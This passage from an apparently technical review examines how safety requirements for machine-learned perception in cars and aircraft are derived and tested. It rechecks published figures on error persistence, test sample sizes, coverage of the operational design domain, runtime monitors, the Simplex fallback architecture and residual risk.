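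| Perception | The tracker extrapolates from earlier markings for at most 0.94 seconds |
| Neural network | Accuracy of at least 0.889 |
| Neural network | Recall (the share of real markings it finds) above 0.910 |
| Neural network | Precision (the share of its detections that are real markings) above 0.995 |
| Neural network | Mean squared position error of correct detections below 0.66 m |

The second row reflects that harm comes from lasting errors. A car 1.8 m wide, centred in a 3.7 m lane, has 0.95 m to spare on each side, so a brief error doesn't push it out of the lane. Shahbeigi and colleagues also allow the network to go at most 94 frames without detecting anything. If the camera takes 100 frames per second, that limit matches the 0.94 seconds of extrapolation, and 143 frames last 1.43 seconds.

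To derive a required accuracy from the 143 frames, they assume that each consecutive wrong frame makes another error more likely by a factor of 1.05. They require the probability of 143 wrong frames in a row to stay below 6 × 10⁻¹⁰, and report that this limits the error rate to 0.027 per frame, which is a minimum accuracy of 0.973. They then relax the required accuracy to 0.889.

### Checking the arithmetic

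Shahbeigi and colleagues don't print the formula behind the limit of 0.027, but this one reproduces it:

P¹⁴³ × 1.05^(143 × 142/2) = 6 × 10⁻¹⁰

The first frame is wrong with probability P. If it is, the second is wrong with probability 1.05P, the third with probability 1.05²P, and so on. Multiplying all 143 probabilities gives the left-hand side, and solving for P gives 0.027.

The calculations from here on use the published figures but are not in the paper. They show, first, that the formula breaks down partway through the window. With P = 0.027, the factor for a single frame passes 1 after about 75 frames and reaches about 28 by the last one, and no probability can exceed 1. If each factor is capped at 1, the same target allows an error rate of about 0.24. Other assumptions about how errors persist give very different limits:

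| Assumption | Highest error rate per frame | Accuracy needed |
|---|---|---|
| Frames are independent | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| Errors grow by 5% per frame, capped at 1 | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| Errors grow by 5% per frame, uncapped (as published) | 0.027 | 0.973 |
| An error lasts for the whole window | 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.9999999994 |

The required accuracy therefore depends almost entirely on how errors persist, and the paper gives no measurements to support the factor of 1.05.

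A simpler model shows why accuracy is the wrong thing to control. Suppose each wrong frame is followed by another wrong frame with a fixed probability q. The probability that all 143 frames are wrong is then P × q¹⁴². A network with an accuracy of 0.889 meets the target if q is below about 0.875. Raising the accuracy to 0.999 would cut errors by a factor of more than 100, yet q would still have to be below about 0.904. At 100 frames per second the car moves only 31 cm between frames, so glare or worn paint that spoils one image will probably spoil the next, and q could easily be higher than either limit. A requirement on how long errors last, tested on continuous video, would address the hazard much more directly than an accuracy score from separate images.

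Shahbeigi and colleagues recognise part of this problem. They write that some inputs may cause errors that persist with certainty, that no probability target can deal with these, and that developers must eliminate them. If validation reveals a reproducible failure, their process must restart. This rule is right, but it makes the safety argument depend on the demanding extra premise that no such inputs remain.

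### Other weak links in the chain

Lowering the figure from 0.973 to 0.889 lets the network make about four times as many errors. Shahbeigi and colleagues justify this by "architectural mitigations and offline validation results", which they don't specify. The relaxed figure may well be harmless, since the capped model would allow even 0.76. But the conclusion relies on the mitigations, so by Jackson's rule they belong among the stated premises.

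The limits on recall and precision combine the error rate of 0.027 with a cap of 79.8% on the share of frames in which the network may detect nothing. The cap treats frames as independent, since 0.798⁹⁴ is about 6 × 10⁻¹⁰. The two figures therefore rest on conflicting assumptions about the same network. Applying the growing-error formula to the 94 frames as well would reduce the cap to about 8%.

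Meeting the final score thresholds doesn't guarantee that the error rate stays within its limit either. In 1,000 frames that all contain a marking, the network could get 907 right, miss the marking in 89, and mistake something else for a marking in 4. Its accuracy would be 0.907, its recall 0.911 and its precision 0.996, so it would pass all three tests. But it would be wrong in 9.3% of frames, more than three times the limit of 2.7%.

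The requirement on position error compares a mean squared error, which is in square metres, with a limit in metres. If the limit means 0.66 m², a network that is always 0.8 m out passes with 0.64 m², although it exceeds 0.66 m in every frame. Squaring the limit to get 0.44 m² would make that network fail, but an average still can't limit long runs of error. A network that is 1 m out for 200 consecutive frames and exact for the next 800 would pass with an average of 0.2 m².

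It is also unclear what period the 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ covers. The calculation applies it to one window of 143 frames, whereas the limits above it are per hour. An hour contains about 2,500 such windows, so 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ per window is about 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, roughly 300 times the 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ allotted to perception. Correcting for this in the published formula would only lower the answer from 0.027 to about 0.026, because the target is spread over 143 factors. But if errors last for the whole window, the permitted error rate would have to fall by the same factor as the target.

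Readers can find these problems because Shahbeigi and colleagues published the numbers and gave a reason for most of the links, whereas SMIRK's matrix of links between requirements contains nothing they could recalculate. The paper by Shahbeigi and colleagues is also short and leaves the full derivations to later work. Its most useful contribution may be the form of the requirements, which state a metric, a threshold, a number of consecutive frames, a probability of failure and the conditions in which the requirement applies.

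Stating the conditions matters because an average can hide poor performance in some of them. A network could reach an overall accuracy of 0.889 by doing well in sunshine, which is common, and badly in rain. Shahbeigi and colleagues therefore divide the operational design domain into smaller sets of conditions and attach the scores to each, until the sets cover everything that affects the network. *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (2025) gives an example in which the detector must correctly locate, from 50 metres away, any pedestrian on or near a crossing in every condition on a specified list. This requirement does not establish whether the test data cover that list.

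### Failure probabilities for learned components in aircraft

Aviation regulators set a quantitative safety objective for each way an aircraft function can fail, with stricter limits for failures that could have worse effects. For minor effects, such as slightly more work for the crew, the limit is 10⁻³ per flight hour. Engineers have long divided these limits among hardware parts, but not software. The guidelines for software deliberately avoid failure probabilities and instead prescribe how rigorously developers must work to find and correct their mistakes (Pai, 2025, *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*).

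Rigorous development isn't enough for a neural network, because even a network developed without mistakes will be wrong on some inputs. Pai expects regulators to require both rigorous development and a share of the quantitative objective. A joint committee founded in 2019 is writing the planned standard for machine learning in aircraft, ED-324 (ARP6983 in the United States). SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the committee's August 2025 presentation, gave June 2026 as the target for publication, but EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), which appeared that June, still listed the standard as under development.

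Pai's example is a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a "No Entry" sign. Pilots are supposed to see such signs themselves, so the effects of a faulty warning count as minor and the objective is 10⁻³ per flight hour. An earlier safety assessment allocated part of that probability to missed signs. After adjustments for flight length and the number of signs, the network and the software that processes its results may together miss a sign with a probability of at most 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxiing operation.

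The network examines 12 images during the approach, and the software confirms a sign if the network finds it in at least six. The warning therefore fails if the network misses the sign in seven or more. Pai treats the images as independent and concludes that the network may miss the sign in at most 10% of them. The probability of failure is then

Σ C(12, i) × 0.1ⁱ × 0.9¹²⁻ⁱ ≈ 5 × 10⁻⁵

where i runs from 7 to 12 and C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images from 12. That is a quarter of the limit.

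The images are far from independent, though. By Pai's figures, a pilot at the maximum taxiing speed needs about 66 m to react and stop, and detection starts at 85 m. All 12 images must therefore be taken within about 1.2 seconds, during which the sign, the light and any dirt on the camera hardly change. In the worst case, the network misses the sign in either all 12 images or none. The network would still meet the 10% limit, but the warning would fail in 10% of approaches, which is 500 times the objective.

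Pai acknowledges that the images are correlated but replies that the independence assumption only serves to set the requirement. Testers must then use realistic image sequences and check every requirement, including the original limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴. The argument is sound with that check but relies mostly on it, because the 10% limit alone doesn't imply the objective. Pai also argues that the derived requirements meet the objective by construction, since random errors lie between the best and the worst possible behaviour. That argument fails if the real network's behaviour is closer to the worst than random errors are. The method also doesn't yet cover false alarms, and Pai says the requirements are too optimistic without them.

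Testing the warning system directly is feasible. Testers who saw no failures in about 15,000 independent and representative approaches could claim, with 95% confidence, that it meets the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴. The same test for the lane-centring system's limit of 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ per hour would take about 640 million hours of driving without a failure. For such a system, engineers have to rely on the derived requirements, so they need evidence about how long errors last.

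## Data requirements and what they can support

A minimum accuracy, such as the 0.889 set for the lane-centring network, means little unless engineers also specify which images to measure it on. Data requirements govern both these test images and the training images.

### Four properties of data

Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, ask developers to write requirements for four properties of their data. SMIRK, the simulated pedestrian brake, has requirements of all four kinds:

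- **Relevance** is how well the data match the conditions in which the system will work. Each SMIRK image must show the road from a camera position like the one on the car.
- **Completeness** is how much of the variation in those conditions the data include. The images must show pedestrians at every pace from standing still to running at 15 km/h.
- **Balance** is how the samples are distributed among classes and features. The data must represent pedestrians fairly by gender and age.
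- **Accuracy** is how well the labels match what the images show. The box around each pedestrian must contain the whole person and be at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that would.

Hawkins and colleagues give examples of what goes wrong without such requirements. DeepMind's model for detecting acute kidney failure learned from patients who were 93.6% male, so its reported accuracy may not hold for women. In a study of retinal images, researchers first used labels decided by a majority vote of three specialists, then had the same specialists settle their disagreements. One model made 30% fewer errors with the second set of labels than with the first.

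### Why compliant data do not determine behaviour

According to the AMLAS guidance, data requirements should make it *possible* to develop a model that meets its safety requirements. This is much weaker than guaranteeing that every model trained on compliant data will meet them.

*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes data as an encoding of the component's specification. The encoding is incomplete, because it gives the right output only for the images in the data set. A high-definition video frame contains more than 6 million numbers, so practically every image on the road will be new.

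Many networks can fit the same data. Suppose that in every training image the pedestrian is darker than the road. One network might learn the shape of a person, and another might learn to detect a dark upright patch. Both would get all the training images right, along with any test images that share this feature, but only the first would detect someone in a pale coat.

The network that the developers get can depend on chance. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) describes image classifiers whose training differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training. The classifiers performed almost equally well on ordinary test images, but their performance on corrupted images differed substantially.

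*Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (2023) isolates the effect even more clearly. The networks had to judge whether objects in an image were the same or different. For each design, five networks started from the same weights and learned from the same data, with only the order of the examples varied. In the two designs that generalised best, most networks did well on all three sets of unfamiliar images, but one network in one design and two in the other did much worse.

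The safety argument therefore needs a further premise to connect data with behaviour, namely a failure rate for the trained network. The evidence for that rate has to come from testing that particular network. If the developers retrain it, even on the same data, they have a new network and need new tests.

### How many tests a failure rate requires

Suppose a network fails in a fraction p of encounters with pedestrians. The probability that it passes n independent tests without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect result, testers set this probability to 5%:

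(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

After n tests without a failure, the testers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate p is at most about 3/n. This approximation works because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p.

Showing a failure rate of 10⁻³ takes about 3,000 failure-free tests, which is feasible on a test track, but showing 10⁻⁸ takes about 300 million. At one test a minute, that would take 570 years, so the tests would have to run in simulation, and the argument would also need the premise that the simulator is realistic enough.

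These are minimum numbers. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n. Even a network that is good enough, with a true failure rate half of 10⁻³, has only a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 tests without a failure. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, gives a formula that limits both the risk of wrongly rejecting a good system and the risk of wrongly accepting a bad one. With both risks at 5%, the formula requires about 31,500 tests for this network.

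Choosing among networks by their test results also weakens the evidence. Suppose developers train 20 networks that all fail at a rate of 10⁻³, and run 3,000 separate tests on each. Each network has a 5% chance of passing every test, so there is a 64% chance that at least one does. If the developers pick that one, its result proves very little. This is a good reason for the AMLAS rule that a separate team must collect the final verification data and hide them from the developers.

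### When the mix of conditions changes

The 3/n bound applies only if the testers draw test inputs from the same distribution that the system will encounter in operation. Wiesbrock illustrates this with a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs measures 94% accuracy, and one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86%. At Germany's actual ratio of about three dogs to four cats, the accuracy is 90.7%. If the maker had promised 90%, the second tester would wrongly reject the system.

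In general, the overall failure rate is a weighted sum,

P(failure) = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₖpₖ

where pᵢ is the failure rate in condition i and wᵢ is the share of encounters that happen in that condition. Here is an invented example for the emergency brake:

| Condition | Pedestrians missed | Share in summer | Share in winter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 70% |
| Rain | 1 in 1,000 | 9% | 20% |
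| Low sun | 1 in 100 | 1% | 10% |
| **All conditions** | | **2.8 missed in 10,000** | **12.7 missed in 10,000** |

The same network misses about 4.5 times as many pedestrians in winter as in summer. A maker who tested only in summer could follow every statistical rule and still get the wrong figure for the year.

If testers record the condition of each test, they can re-weight the results to match a different mix of conditions. Wiesbrock proposes dividing the operational design domain into classes, estimating how often each occurs, and either drawing new tests in those proportions or re-weighting old ones. The estimated proportions become domain assumptions, which somebody has to check against real traffic. But re-weighting can't make up for missing tests. If 1% of encounters happen in low sun and nobody has tested in low sun, the upper bound on the overall failure rate can't fall below 1%,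 however many other tests the network passes.

Setting a separate limit for each condition, as Shahbeigi and colleagues do, avoids the need for weights. A weighted average can't exceed its largest value, so the overall rate then meets the limit for any mix of conditions. Separate limits also protect minorities. Wiesbrock describes a detector that misses light-skinned people at a rate of 10⁻¹⁰ and dark-skinned people at 2 × 10⁻⁸. If the two groups are equally common, the average is about 10⁻⁸, which would satisfy a limit of 10⁻⁸ even though the rate for dark-skinned people is twice that. Proving that both groups meet the limit would take 300 million failure-free tests per group.

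The need for representative tests conflicts with the common advice to make tests difficult. Hawkins and colleagues want verification data to emphasise difficult conditions and test a model "to breaking point". Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, likewise count a drop in measured performance as a sign that new test data are good, and they obtained such drops for a stop-sign recogniser and a railway-track detector. Difficult tests are a sensible way to find faults, but the share of failures in a deliberately difficult test set doesn't estimate the failure rate on the road, so engineers need a second, representative set for that.

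### Covering the operational design domain

Dividing the domain into conditions quickly produces too many to test. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) gives the general rule: multiply together the number of values of each attribute. Ten attributes, such as the weather, the light and the pedestrian's clothing, with three values each give 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations. Showing a failure rate of 10⁻³ in every combination would take about 177 million tests.

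Engineers can shorten the list of parameter combinations. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) describes grouping related parameters, dividing continuous ones into ranges, and removing combinations that are physically impossible or irrelevant to safety. Each removal needs its own justification because it assumes that the combination cannot occur or does not affect safety.

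Another shortcut is to cover every pair of values instead of every full combination. The ten attributes have 405 pairs, and each test covers 45 of them, so a couple of dozen well-chosen tests are enough. But these tests may miss a failure that occurs only when three conditions combine, such as a child in dark clothing at dusk.

Even a data set with an image of every combination may have the combinations in the wrong proportions. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) notes that under European aviation guidance, data should be both complete and representative, but most research addresses only completeness. One exception is a report in which the European regulator EASA and Collins Aerospace used standard statistical tests to compare the durations of flight phases in a data set with the distributions that the operational design domain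 prescribed.

Testers also want to know how much of the domain they haven't seen. *Blind-Spot Mass* builds on the Good–Turing method, which estimates this from the combinations that occur exactly once. If 40 of 1,000 randomly recorded encounters are the only examples of their combination, roughly 4% of future encounters will involve a combination that is not in the data.

*Do Not Forget the Obvious* (2026) recommends reporting results based on scarce data but labelling the evidence as weak. Its proposed protocol tests pedestrian detection separately in conditions such as glare, low light and crowds, and uses an existing detector to find candidate images for some of these conditions. The paper warns that this detector may share blind spots with the one under test. If so, the pedestrians that both detectors miss would be the least likely to enter the test set.

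Testing can also proceed one part of the domain at a time. Schäfer and Cichon (2025), in *Incremental Validation of Automated Driving Functions using Generic Volumes*, divide an operational design domain into "micro-domains" and derive tests for each. They demonstrate the method on a shunting locomotive that has to stop for obstacles, represented by cubes of various sizes. They judge the locomotive's perception by whether it stops safely or crashes.

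The results can be merged into a claim about the whole domain only if the parts together cover the domain and the same version of the system was tested in every part. Tests must also cover the transitions, because a network that works in a tunnel and in low sun may still fail for a second when the car drives out of one into the other. The confidence level for each part must also be raised. With ten parts, each bound has to hold with 99.5% confidence to give 95% confidence that all ten hold. This raises the number of failure-free tests needed in each part from 3/p to about 5.3/p, where p is the bound on the failure rate. For p = 10⁻³, the ten parts together need about 53,000 tests.

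### SMIRK's data and test results

Borg and colleagues published SMIRK's data requirements, data and test results in 2022, so readers can check how well each supports the next. They simulated 4,928 runs with pedestrians, 616 for each of eight figures, and 100 runs with simple shapes such as cubes and cones. They then divided the data by figure, training the network on three adults. The developers tested it on two others, and a separate team verified it on a businesswoman, a child and a construction worker.

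The data set as a whole meets the requirement to include every type of pedestrian, but the training data contained no children or construction workers. This split makes the verification more informative because it tests how the network handles types of people absent from its training. It also shows that meeting the requirement is, on its own, little evidence of what a network has learned.

On both test sets, the component stayed within its 7% limit on missed pedestrians within 50 metres:

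| Data | Missed by the detector alone | Missed with the anomaly detector added |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' test data | 0.28% | 0.31% |
| Verification data | 0.18% | 3.2% |

On the verification data, adding the anomaly detector caused 2,762 extra misses, all within 50 metres. The published results by group show that 2,546 of these were images of men. The only man in the verification data was the construction worker, who appears in about 30,700 of the images taken within 50 metres. The component therefore missed him in about 8% of those images, which is above the limit, although the overall figure of 3.2% is well below it. Borg and colleagues looked more closely at the child, whom they considered the most troublesome case, and found a miss rate of 0.81% within 50 metres.

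The 208,884 images in the verification data can't support a bound of 3/208,884 because they come from only 1,888 simulated runs, each of which contributed about 110 nearly identical images. The runs also follow a regular grid of speeds, angles and distances, which doesn't reflect how often each would occur on a road.

Borg and colleagues tested the whole brake in 25 scenarios, chosen from 2,430 combinations so that every pair of values appeared at least once. SMIRK braked at the first opportunity in all 25, but the car still hit the pedestrian in two of them. In one, the car was travelling at 16 m/s and the pedestrian was running towards it from 20 metres away. Better data couldn't have prevented these collisions, because the network had already detected the pedestrian in time for SMIRK to brake at the first opportunity. Even if the 25 scenarios had been a random sample, they would have shown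 only that SMIRK fails to brake for at most about 11% of pedestrians.

### A stop-sign detector for ISO/PAS 8800

ISO/PAS 8800 is an international specification for the safety of AI in road vehicles. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), a guide for the British standards body BSI, applies it to a network that detects stop signs for a self-driving car. The network must detect a stop sign in 95% of frames where one is within 80 metres. Hawkins combines this requirement with limits on false and misplaced detections into a single score, mean average precision, which must be at least 0.90.

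The developers had about 52,000 images, in 43 classes of sign, from roads in Germany, but the car was meant for the UK. Hawkins explains how they checked the data against five requirements:

| Requirement | How the developers met it |
|---|---|
| The images represent those from the car's camera | They used a different camera with comparable performance and the same resolution |
| All signs are ones found on UK roads | They removed images of other German signs |
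| Each box contains the whole sign, even if something obscures part of it | They trained the labellers and checked random samples |
| Each sign in the UK regulations has equally many images | They merged rare wildlife signs into one class and discarded surplus speed-limit signs |
| The images show every viable combination of weather, light, obstruction and damage | They added synthetic images, partly from generative AI, because too few showed heavy rain |

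Some of these checks are weaker than the requirements. Removing German signs doesn't add the British signs that Germany lacks, so balancing the remaining classes can't give every sign in the UK regulations the same number of images. The last requirement covers six features with three or four values each, which makes 1,728 combinations. For 43 sign classes, that is 74,304 cases, more than there were original images. Excluding combinations that aren't viable would shorten the list, but the example is simplified, and a real project would face the same problem with many more features.

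Hawkins's account also shows why the network itself needs testing. The developers trained many different networks on the same data, then used tests to find the ones that met the requirements. They chose from these the one that best balanced missed signs against false detections.

People who had not worked on the network then created the verification data, which included extra images of difficult combinations such as fog, low light and a partly hidden sign. The chosen network kept its score of 0.90 until the artificial haze reached a setting of 0.5. To turn this setting into a limit for real driving, engineers would have to establish what density of real fog it represents. They could then have the car check for that density while driving.

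### Whether better data make a safer component

There is little direct evidence on how much meeting data requirements improves safety. Rabe (2026), in *Bidirectional Traceability between Datasets and ODDs*, proposes a formal check of whether a data set covers an operational design domain, has enough examples of each scenario and represents the domain without bias. Rabe lists measuring how such checks affect the performance of trained networks as a next step. Sahu and Carlan wrote in 2024 that nobody had yet shown how data quality metrics help to detect or reduce defects. Their own experiments address only detection, because they changed the test data and not the training data.

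The closest result is from Bennaceur and colleagues, who successfully retrained their detector on images of children. This shows that filling a known gap in the data can help a great deal, but not that a data set that meets a general list of requirements produces a safer network than an equally large data set that doesn't.

Testing whether compliant data makes a system safer would require a performance measure that reflects danger. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (2025) argues that the usual benchmark score is a poor indicator of danger, and proposes metrics that concentrate on pedestrians close to the car. The study applied these metrics to 44 networks, from 11 training runs for each of four designs. An experiment on data requirements would also need repeated runs, for both the compliant and the non-compliant data, because a difference between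 two single networks could come from the random seed.

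## Monitoring requirements and fallback

Test results apply only to conditions like those in the test data, and a car on the road will sometimes leave those conditions. A runtime monitor can detect some of these departures and some of the learned component's errors, then switch to a fallback. This supports the safety objective only if the monitor catches the dangerous errors in time and the fallback is safe.

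### What a monitor can check

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) sorts monitors into three types. An operational design domain monitor checks the operating conditions, such as an aircraft's position, usually with sensors other than the camera. Most of these monitors apply explicit rules, which engineers can verify. An out-of-distribution monitor checks whether an input resembles the training data, before the network processes it. An out-of-model-scope monitor checks the network's output or internal values for signs of an error, such as an object that implausibly disappears for a single frame.

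SMIRK's anomaly detector is an out-of-distribution monitor, and its rule rejecting pedestrians detected in mid-air is a plausibility check. Neither can replace the other, because an image's familiarity does not determine whether a network is right about it.

In a set of safety-argument templates for the British defence laboratory Dstl, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) point out that a plausibility check can miss a large change in a network's output caused by a tiny change in its input, because both outputs may lie in the permitted range. A monitor can instead alter the input slightly several times and check whether the output stays the same. But this doesn't reliably detect unfamiliar inputs, because the network may give the same wrong answer every time.

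### Three monitors for a landing aircraft

Dario and colleagues tested one monitor of each type on a network that finds the runway in images taken during landing. They used 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that were not in the training data. The network erred on 20.2% of the images by missing the runway, marking something else or locating the runway too inaccurately.

The first monitor compared the aircraft's position and orientation with the permitted approach path. The operational design domain also required clear daylight, but the monitor couldn't check this because the data contained no weather information. The second monitor measured each image's brightness, saturation, entropy (how varied the pixels are) and quantity of edges. It rejected the image if any of these was more extreme than in nearly all the training images. The third monitor recorded the network's internal values for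 correct detections in training, and rejected a new result if its values fell outside the recorded ranges.

| Monitor | Errors rejected | Errors remaining | Correct results rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% |
| Operating conditions | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% |
| Likeness to training data | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% |
| Internal values | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% |

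Together, the monitors caught almost half of the errors, but they rejected 40.8% of the 2,212 images to do so. This left errors on 10.5% of all images, not much better than the 12.0% that rejecting the same number at random would have left. The error rate fell only from 20.2% across all images to 17.7% among those the monitors accepted.

The monitor for internal values was the most selective. It caught 20% of the errors while rejecting 10.6% of the images, whereas the monitor for operating conditions caught 23% while rejecting 20.5%.

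Dario and colleagues emphasise that the monitors complement each other, because their combined benefit is close to the sum of their separate benefits. The figures support this. If the monitors missed errors independently, 10.0% of the images would still have had undetected errors. But three monitors that rejected images at random would also miss errors independently, so this result is little evidence of how good the monitors are. Dario and colleagues deliberately kept the second monitor simple and acknowledge that false alarms are still too frequent for safety-critical use.

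They also tested the second and third monitors on artificially degraded images. With strong noise, the network made errors on 81.6% of the images. The second monitor rejected every image, but the third missed 94% of the errors, compared with 80% on the original images. A miss rate measured in one set of conditions may therefore be wrong in another.

### The Simplex design

The Simplex architecture combines an untrusted controller with a monitor and a verified fallback. Zheng and colleagues propose it as the runtime layer for systems with learned controllers. In its strictest form, it works as follows:

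1. Engineers define the unsafe states, such as contact between the car and an obstacle.
2. They verify the fallback and calculate the recoverable set, which contains every state from which the fallback can still avoid the unsafe ones.
3. In operation, the untrusted controller proposes a command. The monitor calculates which states the system could reach before the fallback could take over.
4. If all those states are recoverable, the command goes through. Otherwise, the system switches to the fallback.

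The proof is by induction. If the system starts in a recoverable state, every permitted command keeps it in a recoverable state, from which the fallback can keep it safe. The proof places no condition on the untrusted controller, which could issue random commands without making the system unsafe.

For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, let d be the distance, v the speed and a the deceleration that the fallback can achieve. If the brakes act instantly, the recoverable set is

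d ≥ v²/2a

At 20 m/s, a vehicle needs at least 25 m to stop on a dry road that allows braking at 8 m/s², and at least 40 m on a wet road that allows 5 m/s². The recoverable set therefore depends on a domain assumption about grip. A monitor that used the dry-road figure on a wet road would switch to the fallback too late.

Learned perception creates a further difficulty, because the monitor needs an accurate estimate of the system's state. If the network misses a pedestrian 20 m ahead and the monitor gets its distances from the same network, the monitor will calculate that the road is clear and the car is well inside the recoverable set. The induction is still valid, but it doesn't establish safety because its premise about the current state is false.

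Simplex therefore works better for a learned controller with trustworthy sensors than for a learned sensor. With a learned sensor, designers can measure the distance separately, for example with radar. They can also have the monitor consider every state that could have produced the network's output, as the inverse perception contracts do, and switch to the fallback unless all are recoverable.

### Whether the fallback can act in time

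Suppose an error begins when the car is t_h seconds from a collision at its current speed. The monitor raises an alarm after t_d seconds, and the fallback takes effect t_s seconds later. To prevent the collision, it must take effect at least t_r seconds before the car would have hit the obstacle. The timing condition is then

t_d + t_s + t_r ≤ t_h

In the simplified brake, suppose the monitor waits for several suspicious images in a row and takes 0.4 s to raise an alarm. Switching takes 0.1 s and the brakes take 0.5 s to respond, so t_s is 0.6 s. At 20 m/s, the car needs 25 m to brake, a distance it would otherwise cover in 1.25 s, so t_r is 1.25 s. (The car takes 2.5 s to stop, but braking also delays its arrival at the obstacle.)

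The three times add up to 2.25 s, or 45 m of travel. If the error begins 40 m from the obstacle, the car hits it at about 9 m/s (32 km/h) even if the monitor, switch and brakes all perform as specified. If the untrusted controller accelerates at 2 m/s² until the switch, the stopping distance rises to about 48 m.

When the fallback is a human driver, t_s also includes the time the driver needs to look up, understand the situation and brake. Even if the error begins four seconds before the collision, the driver in this example has only 1.75 s to react. In the Tempe crash, the software sounded its alert about 0.2 s before impact.

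Designers can shorten t_d by raising an alarm after one suspicious image, but this produces more false alarms. A monitor can also predict the danger. In *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting*, Sharifi, Stocco and Briand (2024) studied a taxiing aircraft that must stay within 5 m of the centreline. A network estimates the aircraft's distance from the line using camera images. Their monitor uses the network's recent outputs, the measured distances and conditions such as the sun's angle to forecast how far the aircraft will stray. It produces a range of forecasts and acts on a pessimistic one.

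The most accurate forecasts extended only as far ahead as the minimum reaction time. Such forecasts also avoid alarms about harmless errors. Sharifi and colleagues give the example of a car that mistakes a horse-drawn carriage for a truck but keeps a safe distance from it.

### The risk that remains

Monitors miss some errors, and fallbacks can cause harm themselves. The remaining risk per encounter is

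P(error) × P(missed alarm given error) × P(harm given a missed error) + risk from false alarms and fallbacks

*What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) defines a network's error probability by weighting each input by how often it occurs in operation. Both factors therefore change with the weather and the traffic.

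If the network makes an error in one of every 1,000 encounters and the monitor misses 1% of errors, the rate of undetected errors is 10⁻³ × 0.01 = 10⁻⁵. If the monitor misses 30%, the rate is 3 × 10⁻⁴, which is 30 times higher.

Suppose low sun causes 29% of the network's errors and also prevents the monitor from detecting them. Even if the monitor misses only 1% of the other errors, its overall miss rate is about 30%, though a team could easily assume it is 1%. This common-cause failure is especially plausible when the monitor and the network use the same camera. For example, *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components* (2024) describes a learned monitor that takes the same inputs as the component it checks. Bloomfield and colleagues recommend giving the monitor different inputs and a separate computer. They also recommend against using machine learning in monitors,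 because it may make their behaviour impossible to verify.

The table adds the other terms, using invented figures. A missed error causes harm with probability 0.1, and each switch to the fallback causes harm with probability 10⁻⁴. The last row uses the combined miss and false-alarm rates of the three landing monitors.

| Errors missed | False alarms when the network is right | Harm from missed errors | Harm from fallbacks | Total |
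|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | None | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 0 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 1% | 1% | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 30% | 1% | 3.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 52% | 39% | 5.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 9.1 × 10⁻⁵ |

In the second row, the fallbacks cause slightly more harm than the missed errors. In the last row, the monitors reduce the total risk by only 9%, and would increase it if each fallback were twice as dangerous. Bloomfield and colleagues likewise warn that oversensitive monitors can make the wider system unsafe. SMIRK's anomaly detector had this effect on a small scale when it rejected correct detections of pedestrians.

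Splitting the risk into the network's failure rate and the monitor's miss rate reduces testing only if testers can produce network errors faster than they occur in ordinary encounters, for example by simulating fog. To show that the monitor misses at most 1% of errors, testers need about 300 independent errors, all of which the monitor catches. A network that fails once in 1,000 encounters takes about 300,000 encounters to produce that many, which is about as many as testers would need to test the network and monitor together against the limit of 10⁻⁵. If testers produce errors deliberately, the miss rate they measure applies to the errors they chose to produce.

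### Monitors for the assumptions of a proof

A monitor can also check whether the assumptions behind a safety proof currently hold. Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, start from a proof that the system is safe under certain assumptions. They build a monitor for each assumption that estimates the probability that it holds, and then combine the estimates into a confidence that the proof applies. Since the system is safe whenever the assumptions hold,

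P(safe) ≥ P(all assumptions hold)

If the combined confidence doesn't overstate the probability on the right, it doesn't overstate the probability of safety either.

Estimating the probability that an assumption holds helps when a system can't observe this directly. The simplified brake relies on the road allowing a deceleration of at least 8 m/s², which the car can't measure without braking hard. A monitor could estimate the probability that the road allows this from the temperature, the wipers and how the tyres behaved at the last junction.

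Each monitor has to be calibrated, so that when it reports 90% confidence in an assumption, the assumption holds about 90% of the time. If the assumptions are independent and all of them must hold, engineers can multiply the confidences. For example, 90% confidence in the assumption about the road and 95% in the one about the light give 85.5% confidence that both hold.

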